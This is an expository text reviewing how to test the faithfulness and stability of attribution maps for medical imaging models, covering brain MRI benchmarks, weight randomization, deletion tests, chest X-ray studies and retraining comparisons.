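**True positive rate** is the percentage of people for whom the correct region ranks among the brain's top three regions. A region's rank depends on the 99th percentile of the scores inside it, so a few voxels with unusually high scores cannot raise it.

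The **false positive rate** is how often the map gives high scores to clearly unrelated places. The researchers widened the correct region by 2 centimetres on all sides and counted a false positive when a score outside exceeded the 99th percentile of the scores inside.

These rates differ from those used for diagnostic tests, and a single map can count as both a true and a false positive. The table gives results for eight targets, leaving out the brain stem and ventricles. The LRP column shows the lowest and highest values among four standard sets of propagation rules.

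| Target | True positives, Grad-CAM | True positives, SmoothGrad | False positives, LRP | False positives, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, intensity | 71% | 99% | 11–45% | 1% |
| Putamen, intensity | 0% | 99% | 26–48% | 1% |
| Caudate, volume | 84% | 100% | 29–59% | 0% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 99% | 41–72% | 0% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 99% | 86–99% | 4% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 100% | 63–86% | 22% |
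| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 99% | 23–35% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 99% | 8–22% | 2% |

Grad-CAM found the hippocampus in 6% of people, even though the network's predictions depended on it. The coarse grid is a plausible cause, so the researchers also computed Grad-CAM from earlier layers, which have finer grids. When they used the layer group just before the original one, the rate for the hippocampus rose to 65%, but the rate for the caudate fell from 84% to 8%. Without knowing the answer in advance, a user can't tell which layer is right.

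Most of LRP's false positives probably aren't faithful highlights of suppressors, because SmoothGrad also responds to suppressors but highlighted little outside the target on the same networks. This comparison could still miss a suppressor spread thinly over the whole brain, since the scoring keeps only the top 1%. SmoothGrad also had significantly higher relevance mass accuracy than every version of LRP and Grad-CAM. The study's colour charts exaggerate such gaps because they rescale each task so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1.

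### Patterns spread over the brain

Diseases rarely affect just one region, so the single-region targets are only the first of four stages. In the second, Siegel and colleagues invented two diseases. A person "has" the first if the corrected area of the gyrus rectus is above the 60th percentile and the corrected volume of the caudate is at or below the 40th. The other combines a thick postcentral gyrus with a small hippocampus. A correct map has to mark both of a disease's regions. The networks classified 83% and 80% of people correctly, but about 75% of people were healthy controls, so labelling everyone healthy would already be about 75% accurate.

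In the third stage, a network estimated the total volume of white matter hyperintensities, bright spots associated with stroke and dementia. A correct attribution map should therefore highlight each person's own lesions. The network's estimates were very accurate ($R^2$ of 0.93), and SmoothGrad located the lesions best, though its maps of individual people were less sharp than those for the simpler targets.

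In the last stage, a network estimated a person's age from a brain scan. Nobody knows which regions such a network uses, so the researchers compared the 17 highest-scoring regions with 17 that a large study had linked to ageing. SmoothGrad did well again, but this comparison measures plausibility. A faithful map would score poorly if the network relied on regions the study had not linked to ageing.

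The lesion stage may also overrate attribution methods. Clark and colleagues warn that benchmarks do this when the correct answer is easy to see, as lesions often are. In their watermark experiment, the presence of a watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave to that area, while its usefulness during training explained at most 3%. They call for benchmarks in which the informative features blend into the background. The corrected measurements of low-contrast structures such as the putamen come closer to this than lesions do, and LRP and Grad-CAM performed poorly on them.

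### Why photographs gave the opposite ranking

Siegel and colleagues ran the same methods on 7,769 photographs with outlined objects. This time, LRP and Grad-CAM scored high, and SmoothGrad did comparatively poorly. They conclude that these two popular methods, LRP and Grad-CAM, suit photographs but transfer badly to brain scans. Grad-CAM relies on late layers, where a network for photographs combines edges and shapes into objects. A small bright lesion isn't a composite object and may disappear on those layers' coarse grid.

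The reversal is a good reason not to choose a method for MRI by its reputation on photographs. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the type of image was not the only difference. The photograph network sorted pictures into classes while most of the brain networks estimated a number, and the researchers discarded negative scores for photographs but not for scans. The outlines also only approximate the regions a network uses, since it may recognize a boat partly by the water.

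The researchers suspect that LRP's propagation rules are at fault. Standard rule sets give more weight to contributions that raise the output than to those that lower it, which they may ignore altogether. That may help to find an object in a photograph, but a network must use both kinds of contribution to estimate a volume. The rules may also pull relevance towards sharp boundaries, and extreme voxel values may inflate it. Clark and colleagues' results on photographs offer some support for the suspicion about boundaries. When they inverted the colour code so that dark pixels had high values, one version of LRP gave the watermark less importance, but the version with unequal weighting still highlighted it, much as an edge detector does.

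These results don't refute LRP as a whole, since its most basic rule, which amounts to multiplying each input by its gradient, performed well on the brain scans. Siegel and colleagues therefore treat standard LRP as provisional until someone develops rules adapted to brain data. Böhle and colleagues' Alzheimer's maps used a rule from the same family as the ones that failed here, so another method needs to confirm the pattern in the hippocampus.

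The main results held for a second architecture, DenseNet-121, but both networks are convolutional and all the data are structural MRI from a single study. The University of Tübingen's *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, a project that runs from 2026 to 2028, is meant to extend such targets to more architectures and clinical patterns. Until then, a team that explains a transformer or an X-ray model should build its own task, using the same architecture, preprocessing and software as the real model. This takes a lot of computing time. Each network in the blanking check took about two days on a high-end graphics processor, which is why faster checks are appealing.

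### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the best-known quick check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map at each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that hardly changes cannot explain what the trained network learned. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

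Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network was given random weights, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map as before. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector.

The result for Integrated Gradients depends on how one measures similarity. Its signed scores lost all correlation with the originals almost immediately, but its absolute scores did not, and viewers could still make out the bird in the photograph. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise notes that some measures distinguished between maps that looked nearly the same.

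The choice of images also affects the test result. On a photograph of a single bird, a good map and a mere outline look alike because there is only the bird to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed.

Passing is weak evidence that a map is correct, because a map can depend on the model's weights and still highlight the wrong place. Grad-CAM passes, but it found the putamen in 0% of people in Siegel and colleagues' test.

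In *LAYER*, Zeng, Perti and colleagues (2025) studied a network that detects a type of muscular back pain in 3D ultrasound. Their method scores each of six tissue layers, such as fat or muscle, by how much masking it changes the output. When they gave the network random weights, the average score fell from 0.125 to less than 0.0001, which they take as evidence that the scores reflect learning. But an untrained network may give nearly the same output for every scan, which would shrink every score whatever the attribution method. Checking whether the ranking of the layers changed would be more informative.

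### Deleting what the map highlights

A deletion test removes parts of an image step by step, starting with those that score highest on the attribution map, and records the model's confidence. A faster fall in confidence gives a smaller area under the confidence curve, which is supposed to indicate a more faithful map. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the highest-scoring parts first. Neither test requires a known answer or a new network, so researchers can run both on the real clinical model.

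The difficulty is choosing what to replace the deleted parts of an image with. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested this on a transformer that classifies breast MRI as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They first replaced the deleted patches with an extreme black that never occurs in real scans. The area under the curve was 0.347 for Grad-CAM and 0.355 for patches deleted in random order, so Grad-CAM's map seemed barely better than random. They then made the model skip the deleted patches, which transformers allow. Grad-CAM's area was now 0.336, but the area for random deletion rose to 0.512.

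This is probably because black patches disrupt the network's predictions wherever they are placed, which hides the difference between good and bad maps. HiResCAM, another method in the comparison, looked slightly worse than random with black patches and clearly better than random without them. The network was only moderately accurate (57% on three classes), so the ranking of methods may not carry over to stronger models, but the warning about black patches applies more generally.

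Convolutional networks cannot skip patches of an image, so one can either fill a removed patch with realistic content or delete the same features from all the training images and retrain the network. Poolpol and colleagues report that in an earlier benchmark that used retraining, several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking. But retraining tests a new network instead of the original. If the left and right hippocampus carry the same information, a network trained without the left one can use the right one, even if the original network never did.

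A deletion test can also favour one method by design. Zeng and colleagues report that their scores beat Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad at both deletion and insertion. But they define a layer's score by masking that layer, so a test that removes layers in order of score measures nearly the same thing as the score itself. In any deletion test, maps also score higher for marking suppressors.

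### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied four tests to eight attribution methods in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They used two public sets of chest X-rays, one of 10,675 images for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and one of 14,863 for pneumonia. Experts had outlined each pneumothorax and drawn boxes around areas of pneumonia.

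The test of **utility** measured how well a map matches the experts' marks. The researchers treated each pixel's score as a prediction that the pixel lies inside the mark, and computed the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the mark, and recall is the share of the mark that the map highlights. A perfect map has an area of 1.

The study compared each map with an average mask, made by averaging all the expert marks in the training and validation images. This mask shows where the disease usually appears and is the same for every patient, regardless of the X-ray or the network. For pneumothorax, the average mask scored 0.142, while the attribution methods ranged from 0.024 to 0.224. For pneumonia, the mask scored 0.465 and the methods ranged from 0.160 to 0.519. The best method for both diseases was XRAI, which builds on Integrated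 Gradients and scores whole regions instead of pixels. The other seven methods did no better than the average mask. Networks trained directly on the experts' marks scored highest, with 0.404 for pneumothorax and 0.596 for pneumonia.

A method passed the **weight randomization** test if its map from the randomized network resembled the original map less than maps of two different patients usually resemble each other. **Repeatability** compared maps from two separately trained networks with the same architecture, and **reproducibility** compared maps from two different architectures. All three tests used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with nothing in common. A method passed the last two tests if the similarity was at least 0.5.

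| Method | Better than the average mask | Passes randomization | Repeatable | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Neither | Pneumonia only | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia only | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated Gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | Neither | Pneumonia only | Neither | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia only | Pneumonia only |
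| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia only |
| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia only | Neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia only |

No method passed every test. XRAI was the best at localization and the most stable, with a repeatability of 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia, but it failed the randomization test on both datasets. A method that responds little to the weights will give similar maps for two sets of weights, so its stability is little reason to prefer it. SmoothGrad had the lowest repeatability, at 0.176 and 0.270 respectively.

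These results conflict with those of other studies. Guided backpropagation passes the randomization test here but fails Adebayo and colleagues' version, perhaps partly because Arun and colleagues set their own pass mark. SmoothGrad does badly here but very well in a study of brain scans. The two SmoothGrad studies used different types of image, different networks and different ways of scoring the maps, so neither ranking refutes the other.

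More importantly, the utility test has no known answer in the sense of this section. A patient with a pneumothorax often has a chest tube, and much of the tube may lie outside the expert's outline. If the network relies on the tube, a faithful map will score poorly, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge. Their results show that these maps shouldn't be used to show a doctor where the disease is, but are much weaker evidence about whether the maps are faithful. To locate disease, Arun and colleagues recommend training a network for that purpose instead.

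The average mask deserves wider use as a baseline. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of heatmaps for models that recognize AI-generated pictures, argues that heatmaps should beat the best trivial alternative, not just a random map. In medicine, that alternative could be the average mask or an edge detector, both of which take minutes to compute.

### Newer models and written rationales

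More recent studies also give reason for caution. *Signal or noise?* (2026) evaluated common attribution methods on networks that read ECGs and recommends using the methods cautiously, with sanity checks specific to the task. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested eleven existing methods on models that take an X-ray and answer in text, and found none consistently faithful. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, both common choices for ordinary image classifiers, did poorly.

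Such models can also generate a written explanation, for example "pneumonia, because of the shadow in the lower left lung". This explanation is itself a model output and may have little to do with how the model arrived at the diagnosis. It can still be tested against a known answer by changing the input in a way that should change the rationale. If someone edits out the shadow and the model still mentions it, the description didn't come from the image. A subtler test adds a hint, such as a note that a senior colleague suspects pneumonia. If the hint changes the diagnosis but the rationale mentions only the shadow, the rationale is incomplete. A rationale that changes with the image is encouraging but not conclusive, because the model may describe the image correctly and still base its diagnosis on something else. Edited images also carry the same risk as black patches, so it helps to make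 a similar edit in an irrelevant part of the X-ray and check whether the answer changes anyway.

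## Retraining the model and comparing the explanations

An attribution map of a clinical model describes only one trained network, even when the attribution method has passed tests with a known ground truth. Retraining with a different random seed changes the starting weights, the order of the training images and the random distortions applied to them. The new network may be just as accurate but rely on other parts of the image. A claim about the disease should not depend on which network a team happened to train.

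### Why equally accurate models rely on different features

Correlated features are a common reason. Suppose a model diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from one measurement of the left hippocampus, $x_L$, and one of the right, $x_R$. Each equals the diagnosis (+1 or −1, equally common) plus noise with a variance of 1, and the noise on the two sides has a correlation of 0.9. The model computes

$$f = w\,x_L + (1-w)\,x_R$$

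and the noise in its output has a variance of $1-0.2\,w(1-w)$. A model that uses only the left side ($w=1$) classifies 84.1% of people correctly, and so does a model that uses only the right ($w=0$). The best model, with $w=0.5$, reaches 84.8%. In a test set of 200 people, that is a difference of about one person.

A deep network has a huge number of weights and many near-ties like this one, so the seed can determine which side it uses. One network's map may then mark only the left hippocampus and another's only the right, and both maps would be faithful. Their disagreement shows that the model can do without either side as long as it has the other. This also happens outside brain imaging. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), a review, notes that models of similar accuracy can produce very different maps, citing work on skin cancer among its examples.

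Developers can reduce the variation by adding a penalty on squared weights. In the example, this moves every run towards $w=0.5$, because an even split has the smallest sum of squares. But increasing stability may reduce accuracy. *Interpretable machine learning for dementia*, another review, describes a trade-off between the reliability of feature weights and performance in models that predict cognition.

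### How to run the comparison

1. Split the patients into training, validation and test sets once, and keep the split.
2. Train at least ten models that differ only in their seed.
3. Drop models that are clearly less accurate than the rest, and report how many.
4. Compute maps with one method and fixed settings, for test patients whom all the remaining models classify correctly.
5. Compare the models' maps patient by patient, and then compare their group averages.
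6. Repeat with different training samples, keeping the same test patients.
7. Repeat with other architectures, using several seeds for each.

Changing one thing at a time shows why explanations disagree. If a team trains each architecture only once, it can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the seed. An editorial, *Advances in explainable analysis methods for cognitive and computational neuroscience*, calls for tests across preprocessing pipelines, cohorts and hardware as well. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* found no evaluation of robustness in 62 of 75 studies.

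Step 3 needs a rule for "clearly less accurate". Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, trained 200 language models to tell news from opinion in French articles. They kept the 100 most accurate, after checking that the best accuracy $a$ and the worst accuracy $b$ in this group did not differ significantly on the $t$ test texts:

$$z = \frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/t}} < 1.96, \qquad p=\frac{a+b}{2}$$

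In medicine this rule can be too lenient, because test sets are often small. With 60 patients, accuracies of 83% and 90% give a $z$ of about 1.6, so the two models count as equivalent. Reporting the range of accuracies too is better. Step 4 also makes the results look better than they are, because it leaves out the patients on whom the models disagree.

### Unstable models and unstable methods

When two explanation maps differ, either the networks use different features or the attribution method is erratic. To tell which, Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, tested the method first. They trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease in maps of grey matter, the tissue that shrinks in the disease. The scans came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large research cohort. To explain a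 network, they searched by computer for a small, smooth region (a mask) where adding grey matter would make the network classify patients as healthy.

The masks were stable when the network was kept fixed. The researchers scored how similarly two masks were spread over 120 brain regions, where 1 means identical proportions. Masks from different scans of the same patient scored 0.94 on average. Group masks computed on ADNI and on an Australian cohort scored between 0.89 and 0.99.

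The researchers then retrained the network. Masks from networks with the same training data but different starting weights scored only 0.69. When the training data also changed, the score was 0.65, even though these networks had similar test accuracies, from 86% to 90%. Changing the training data therefore added little to the effect of changing the starting weights. However, any two training sets in this five-way split share three quarters of their patients, so data from another hospital could have a much larger effect.

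The researchers also applied masks made for one network to another. A mask typically reduced its own network's probability of Alzheimer's almost to zero, but a network with the same training data and different starting weights still gave the patients' masked scans an average probability of 0.82. This is good evidence that the networks relied on different voxels, although a mask's effect may also depend on quirks of the network it was made for. The networks agreed more at the level of brain regions. For all five networks trained on different splits, the five most heavily masked regions included at least one hippocampus and one parahippocampal gyrus, the fold next to it.

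Eitel and Ritter (2019), in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, used retraining to choose between attribution methods. They trained ten networks on ADNI scans with identical settings. The average guided backpropagation maps differed visibly between networks, with the hippocampus prominent in only some. By their measures, guided backpropagation and LRP were still the most consistent of the four methods tested, and they argued that consistent methods are preferable.

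*Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) objects that this ranking assumes the ten networks had learned the same thing. If they hadn't, a faithful method should give different maps. Adebayo and colleagues had found that guided backpropagation responds little to the weights, and the review adds that it may be stable simply for that reason. The objection is convincing. Retraining can show how far a conclusion depends on the seed, but it cannot rank attribution methods by itself.

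### Measures of agreement

| Measure | What it compares | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | The order of the voxels' scores in two maps | Most voxels are unimportant, and their order can dominate |
| Overlap of top regions | The share of the highest-scoring regions that two maps have in common | Large regions may enter every list |
| Structural similarity | Local brightness, contrast and pattern | An empty background counts as agreement |
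| Intraclass correlation | The share of the variation in scores that comes from the voxels, not from the models | Models that use different score scales lower it, even if they agree on the pattern |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | The variation within the average map, divided by the variation between models | It can stay the same when models stop agreeing on the pattern |
| Correlation with the mean map | Each map and the average of the others | It ignores differences in the overall level |

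Shared anatomy can inflate measures of agreement such as structural similarity. If the background fills 60% of the image and both maps are zero there, their average similarity is about 0.6 even when they have nothing in common inside the brain. That is above the threshold of 0.5 that Arun and colleagues used for chest X-rays. The simplest remedy is to compute the measure only inside the brain.

The size of brain regions similarly affects the overlap of top regions between runs. Eitel and Ritter ranked the regions in the three ways Böhle and colleagues had used and counted how many of the top ten the runs shared.

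| Method | By total score | By score per volume | By ratio to healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 97% | 88% | 78% |
| Guided backpropagation | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| Occlusion (hiding one patch at a time) | 85% | 74% | 68% |
| Gradient times input | 73% | 69% | 46% |

Large regions such as the white matter and the cerebellum collect the most relevance in any case, so LRP looks almost perfectly stable by total score. Agreement is lowest for the ratio to healthy people, which is the measure closest to a claim about the disease. The true figures are probably a little lower still, because the published averages seem to include each run's perfect match with itself. The averages are all multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which fits a full ten-by-ten grid but not the 45 pairs of different runs. Without the self-matches, 46% becomes about 40%.

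Bogaert and colleagues examined the signal-to-noise ratio. If $a_{s,i}$ is the score that model $s$ gives to feature $i$, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathrm{mean}_s\,a_{s,i}\big)}{\mathrm{mean}_i\big(\mathrm{Var}_s\,a_{s,i}\big)}$$

Suppose two models give four features the scores (2, 3, 4, 5) and (0, 1, 2, 3). The scores follow the same pattern and differ only in level. Swapping the two models' scores for the second and fourth features gives (2, 1, 4, 3) and (0, 3, 2, 5). The correlation between the models' scores drops from 1 to 0.12, but the ratio stays the same, because each feature still has the same mean and variance across the two models.

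Bogaert and colleagues therefore prefer the correlation with the mean map, together with plots of how much each feature's score varies. When they compare a model's map with the mean, they leave that map out of the mean. This matters when there are few models, because each of ten unrelated maps would still have a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{10}\approx 0.32$ with a mean that includes it.

A low intraclass correlation also needs interpretation. In *Understanding the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Biomarker Research*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained ten networks with different seeds on scans from 166 people with Alzheimer's and 512 healthy people. None of the six attribution methods they tested reached an intraclass correlation above 0.5. But they sorted the scores in each map from highest to lowest before comparing scores at the same rank, so their measure seems to test whether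 the maps have similar scores, regardless of where in the brain those scores are. The networks were also only 75% accurate, which is about as accurate as labelling every participant healthy. The maps may have been unstable because the networks had learned little for them to show.

High agreement can be just as ambiguous. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* reports strong consistency across retrained models that check image quality, with a difference in means of only 0.001 on one set of chest X-rays. An average can stay the same while individual maps change, for instance, if two models each mark the right place in 86% of images but fail on different ones.

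Smoothing also raises the correlation between maps. Suppose two maps share a broad pattern with a variance of 1, and each has independent voxel-by-voxel noise with a variance of 4. Their correlation is $1/(1+4)=0.2$. Averaging over blocks of 27 voxels leaves the broad pattern almost unchanged but divides the noise variance by 27, which raises the correlation to about 0.87. The higher number is relevant to claims about regions but misleading for claims about the exact outline on a patient's scan. A team should choose the smoothing before seeing the results and report agreement with and without it.

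All these measures need a baseline. One option is the similarity between one model's maps for different patients, which shows how much agreement comes from ordinary anatomy. Another is to train several networks on shuffled labels and compare their maps. If these maps agree almost as well as those from networks trained on the correct labels, the agreement comes mainly from the images and the attribution method and is not evidence of a stable disease pattern.

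### How reliable an average map is

Averaging over models makes a map more repeatable, and a formula from psychological testing, the Spearman-Brown formula, gives the size of the gain. Ten models form $10\times 9/2=45$ pairs. Suppose their maps correlate at $r=0.3$ on average. One can think of each map as a common part with a variance of 0.3, which appears whatever the seed, and an individual part with a variance of 0.7. Averaging $k$ maps keeps the common part and divides the variance of the individual part by $k$. The common part then makes up this share of the variance of the average:

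$$R_k=\frac{r}{r+(1-r)/k}=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

For ten maps, this gives $10\times0.3/(1+9\times0.3)\approx 0.81$, which is the correlation to expect between the current average map and the average from ten more models. A reliability of 0.9 would take 21 models. If the maps correlated at only 0.1 instead of 0.3, ten models would give 0.53, and reaching 0.9 would take 81 models.

The average map is repeatable but not necessarily correct. It retains whatever the individual maps share, including artifacts of the attribution method and any shortcut in the training data, and using more seeds makes these errors look more certain.

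The formula also assumes that the models scatter around a single pattern. Suppose five networks use the left hippocampus and five the right, with correlations of 0.675 within each group and zero between the groups. The average over the 20 pairs within groups and the 25 pairs between them is again 0.3. But the mean map now shows both sides, although each network uses only one, and ten new networks might split seven to three, which would change the map. Printing the full grid of correlations reveals such groups. It also makes clear that the 45 correlations are not independent, because each model appears in nine of them. A confidence interval should therefore come from resampling the models instead of the pairs.

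A hospital that uses one of the ten models cannot explain it with the average map. It could instead use the average output of all ten models, but it would then have to run all ten for every patient. For gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the average of the ten signed maps is exactly the map of this combined model, provided that all ten use the same baseline or reference data.

### Stability as a stand-in for clinical relevance

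The large study *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (*Medical Image Analysis*, June 2026) goes further and recommends stability as a measure of an explanation's quality. It compares seven metrics that automatically score attribution maps, applying them to eight attribution methods, including gradient-based methods and methods that, like LRP, break down the output. The researchers used structural MRI scans from UK Biobank and ADNI, with two prediction tasks and several architectures.

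They assessed the metrics at three levels. The first was agreement with clinical relevance, for which they used three standards:

- voxel-based morphometry, a statistical method that looks for differences in brain tissue voxel by voxel
- associations with the volumes of brain regions
- the judgments of expert radiologists

Many widely used metrics had almost no correlation with this clinical evidence. At the second level, the researchers tested whether a metric's scores reflected the quality of the explanation or just the network's architecture, which often had a significant influence. At the third level, they assessed how stable the metrics themselves were and how much computation they required. Only one metric, which the researchers call Robustness, did well at all three levels. It measures how stable explanations are across random training initializations. The researchers conclude that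 it is a superior and scalable proxy for clinical validity.

This is evidence that more stable maps tend to be more plausible, at least for these methods and brain scans. A likely reason is that random noise in a map lowers both its stability and its match with anatomy. The metric also needs no expert outlines, although a team with only one model has to train several more to use it.

Stable maps are not necessarily faithful. All three standards measure plausibility, and none tests which voxels the network needs. In an Alzheimer's study, even a program that colours every hippocampus red would probably do well on both the metric and the standards. LRP was the most stable method in Eitel and Ritter's comparison, but standard versions of it often highlighted the wrong places in Siegel and colleagues' tests with known answers. XRAI was the most stable method on chest X-rays but failed the test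 with randomized weights.

Explanations can be stable across retrained networks even when the networks rely on a shortcut. If patients and healthy people were scanned on different machines, every network may learn to recognize the machine, whatever its random seed. A faithful explanation method would then give the same map for every network, and the stability score would be high. Comparing the map with medical knowledge might expose the shortcut, but only if the map looked wrong.

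The metric can also penalize a faithful method. In the hippocampus example, a method that correctly shows which side each network uses scores lower than one that always marks both. The score is therefore best used after the attribution method has passed a ground-truth test and a randomization test. Low stability then mostly reflects differences between the models, and a method is less likely to have scored high by ignoring those differences.

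### Changing the preprocessing or the architecture

Preparing the scans differently can change a map more systematically than changing the seed does. Cho and Wallraven (2022), in *Do pre-processing and augmentation help explainability?*, trained networks to estimate age from 1,452 brain scans. They compared scans with and without registration (warping each brain to a standard shape), and training with and without augmentation (randomly flipping and distorting the scans). They trained each of the four combinations 100 times with different seeds. The seed also changed the split between training and validation data, so the study can't separate the effect of the split from the seed's other effects.

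The researchers counted the voxels that scored highly in more than half of the runs. Agreement between runs was highest with both registration and augmentation, and registration mattered more. With registration, the networks' maps highlighted the ventricles and other structures deep in the brain, whereas without it they mostly highlighted the occipital lobe at the back. A paper that used only one of these setups could have reported the highlighted regions as the parts of the brain that show ageing.

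The maps came from guided backpropagation, which tends to trace edges. Registration puts the edges of all brains in nearly the same place, so some of the extra agreement may be unrelated to what the networks learned. Unregistered brains also fit a standard atlas poorly, which could have shifted some highlights into the wrong region. Even so, the study is a good reason to report the preprocessing with any list of important regions.

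Differences between architectures can be even larger. Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026), in *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, trained seven architectures on scans from 101 people with schizophrenia and 91 healthy people. They expected networks that detect real effects of the illness to highlight the same anatomy. The networks' accuracies did not differ significantly, but their Grad-CAM maps differed widely, and for some networks most of the highlighted area lay outside the brain.

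Jelitzki and colleagues kept the two architectures with the most plausible maps. For each one, they looked for voxels where the maps of patients and healthy people differed, and took the top 1%. The two sets had no voxel in common. When they relaxed the threshold, the overlap was mainly in the right frontal lobe, and two frontal regions appeared in every version of the analysis. They take the match with earlier research on schizophrenia as support for their approach.

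This support is weak because the researchers had already excluded the five architectures with less plausible maps, and because the frontal lobes are so large that two unrelated maps could easily overlap there. They also analysed only one trained network per architecture, so some of the divergence may come from the random seed. Grad-CAM may also cause some of it, since it often missed the right region in Siegel and colleagues' tests. The disagreement is still a strong reason not to name a biomarker on the basis of one network's map.

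Explanations from different types of model can agree when the features are coarser. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* describes a study that predicted age from the thickness and area of whole cortical regions. SHAP explanations were consistent across a linear model, a Gaussian process and a set of decision trees. Using a few measurements per region instead of many neighbouring voxels leaves fewer interchangeable features for the models to rely on.

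### Gene networks and clinical risk scores

Some neural networks for molecular data are structured according to known biology. Each node stands for a gene or a pathway (a group of genes that work together), and nodes are connected only where databases record a relationship. Researchers can rank the nodes by importance and interpret the ranking as a finding about the disease. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) retrained one such network, P-NET, which models prostate cancer using patients' mutation data, and found that the importance of its nodes varied.

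They also found that some nodes rank high because of their position in the network. Retraining cannot average out this bias, because the wiring is the same in every run. One control is to train the same wiring on artificial data in which every gene predicts the diagnosis equally well. If a node still stands out, the wiring explains its high rank there, and its importance in the real model deserves less weight.

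Changing the seed only produces models that training happens to reach. For clinical risk scores, *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* (Ning, Ong and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more thorough method, ShapleyVIC, which searches for other models that predict nearly as well as the best one. It starts with the best logistic regression, a standard model for risk scores, and generates many variants with different weights. It keeps the variants whose prediction error is close to the minimum, for example within 5%, and computes a Shapley-based importance for each variable in each of them. It then gives each variable an average importance, with an interval that shows how much that importance varies across good models.

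In the hippocampus example, the good models would include those that use only the left side, those that use only the right, and every mixture in between. The interval for each side would be wide, so a reader could see that neither is essential, which a single model's SHAP values would not show.

In a later study, Ning and colleagues used ShapleyVIC to build a score for early death or unplanned readmission after hospital discharge. The method selected 6 of 41 candidate variables, and the score performed about as well as a 16-variable score based on a conventional machine-learning ranking. The method starts by dropping variables whose interval includes zero, which simplifies the score but is risky when features are interchangeable. If models can perform well without the left hippocampus or without the right, but not without both, the method could drop both. It is safer to remove one variable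 at a time and refit the model after each removal.

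## Changing the attribution method, its settings and the software

A team can also keep one trained network and explain it in several ways. Siegel and colleagues did this with a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan. They applied it to scans of 142 people with multiple sclerosis and of healthy people of similar age, sex, education, income and genetic background. Multiple sclerosis damages the white matter and often enlarges the ventricles. Such networks tend to overestimate patients' ages, and the researchers wanted to know which parts of the scan were responsible.

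They compared the two groups' attribution scores voxel by voxel. With LRP, the ventricles scored higher in patients, which suggests that the network used large ventricles as evidence of old age. Excitation Backprop, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM gave the same result. With SmoothGrad, Input × Gradient and DeepLift (which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image), the ventricles scored lower in patients, which would suggest that the network had learned to ignore the damage. Both results were statistically significant and recurred in a second network trained with a different seed, so more patients or seeds would probably not have resolved the disagreement.

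### Different questions and different settings

A map of slopes and a map that divides up the output can disagree and both be right, although Siegel and colleagues call the two accounts mutually exclusive. If the predicted age stops rising once the ventricles reach a certain size, the slope for a patient beyond that point is zero, but the ventricles still contribute a lot to the prediction. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because DeepLift also divides up the output but agreed with SmoothGrad.

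Settings can also change a map, some much more than others. The table shows examples from Siegel and colleagues. The first two come from their tasks with known answers.

| Setting | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Layer used for Grad-CAM | Last, third or second group of layers | The map found the pallidum in 71%, 90% or 20% of people |
| LRP rule | A different rule in the first layer only | False positives for the hippocampus fell from 68% to 41% |
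| Sign of the scores | Positive scores only, or absolute values | Similar results for multiple sclerosis |
| Threshold | From no cut-off to the top 1% of scores | Hardly any change in the ranking of the methods |

Papers often omit which output the map explains. A classifier computes a raw score $s$ and converts it to a probability $p$. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the two gradients are related by

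$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}=p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}$$

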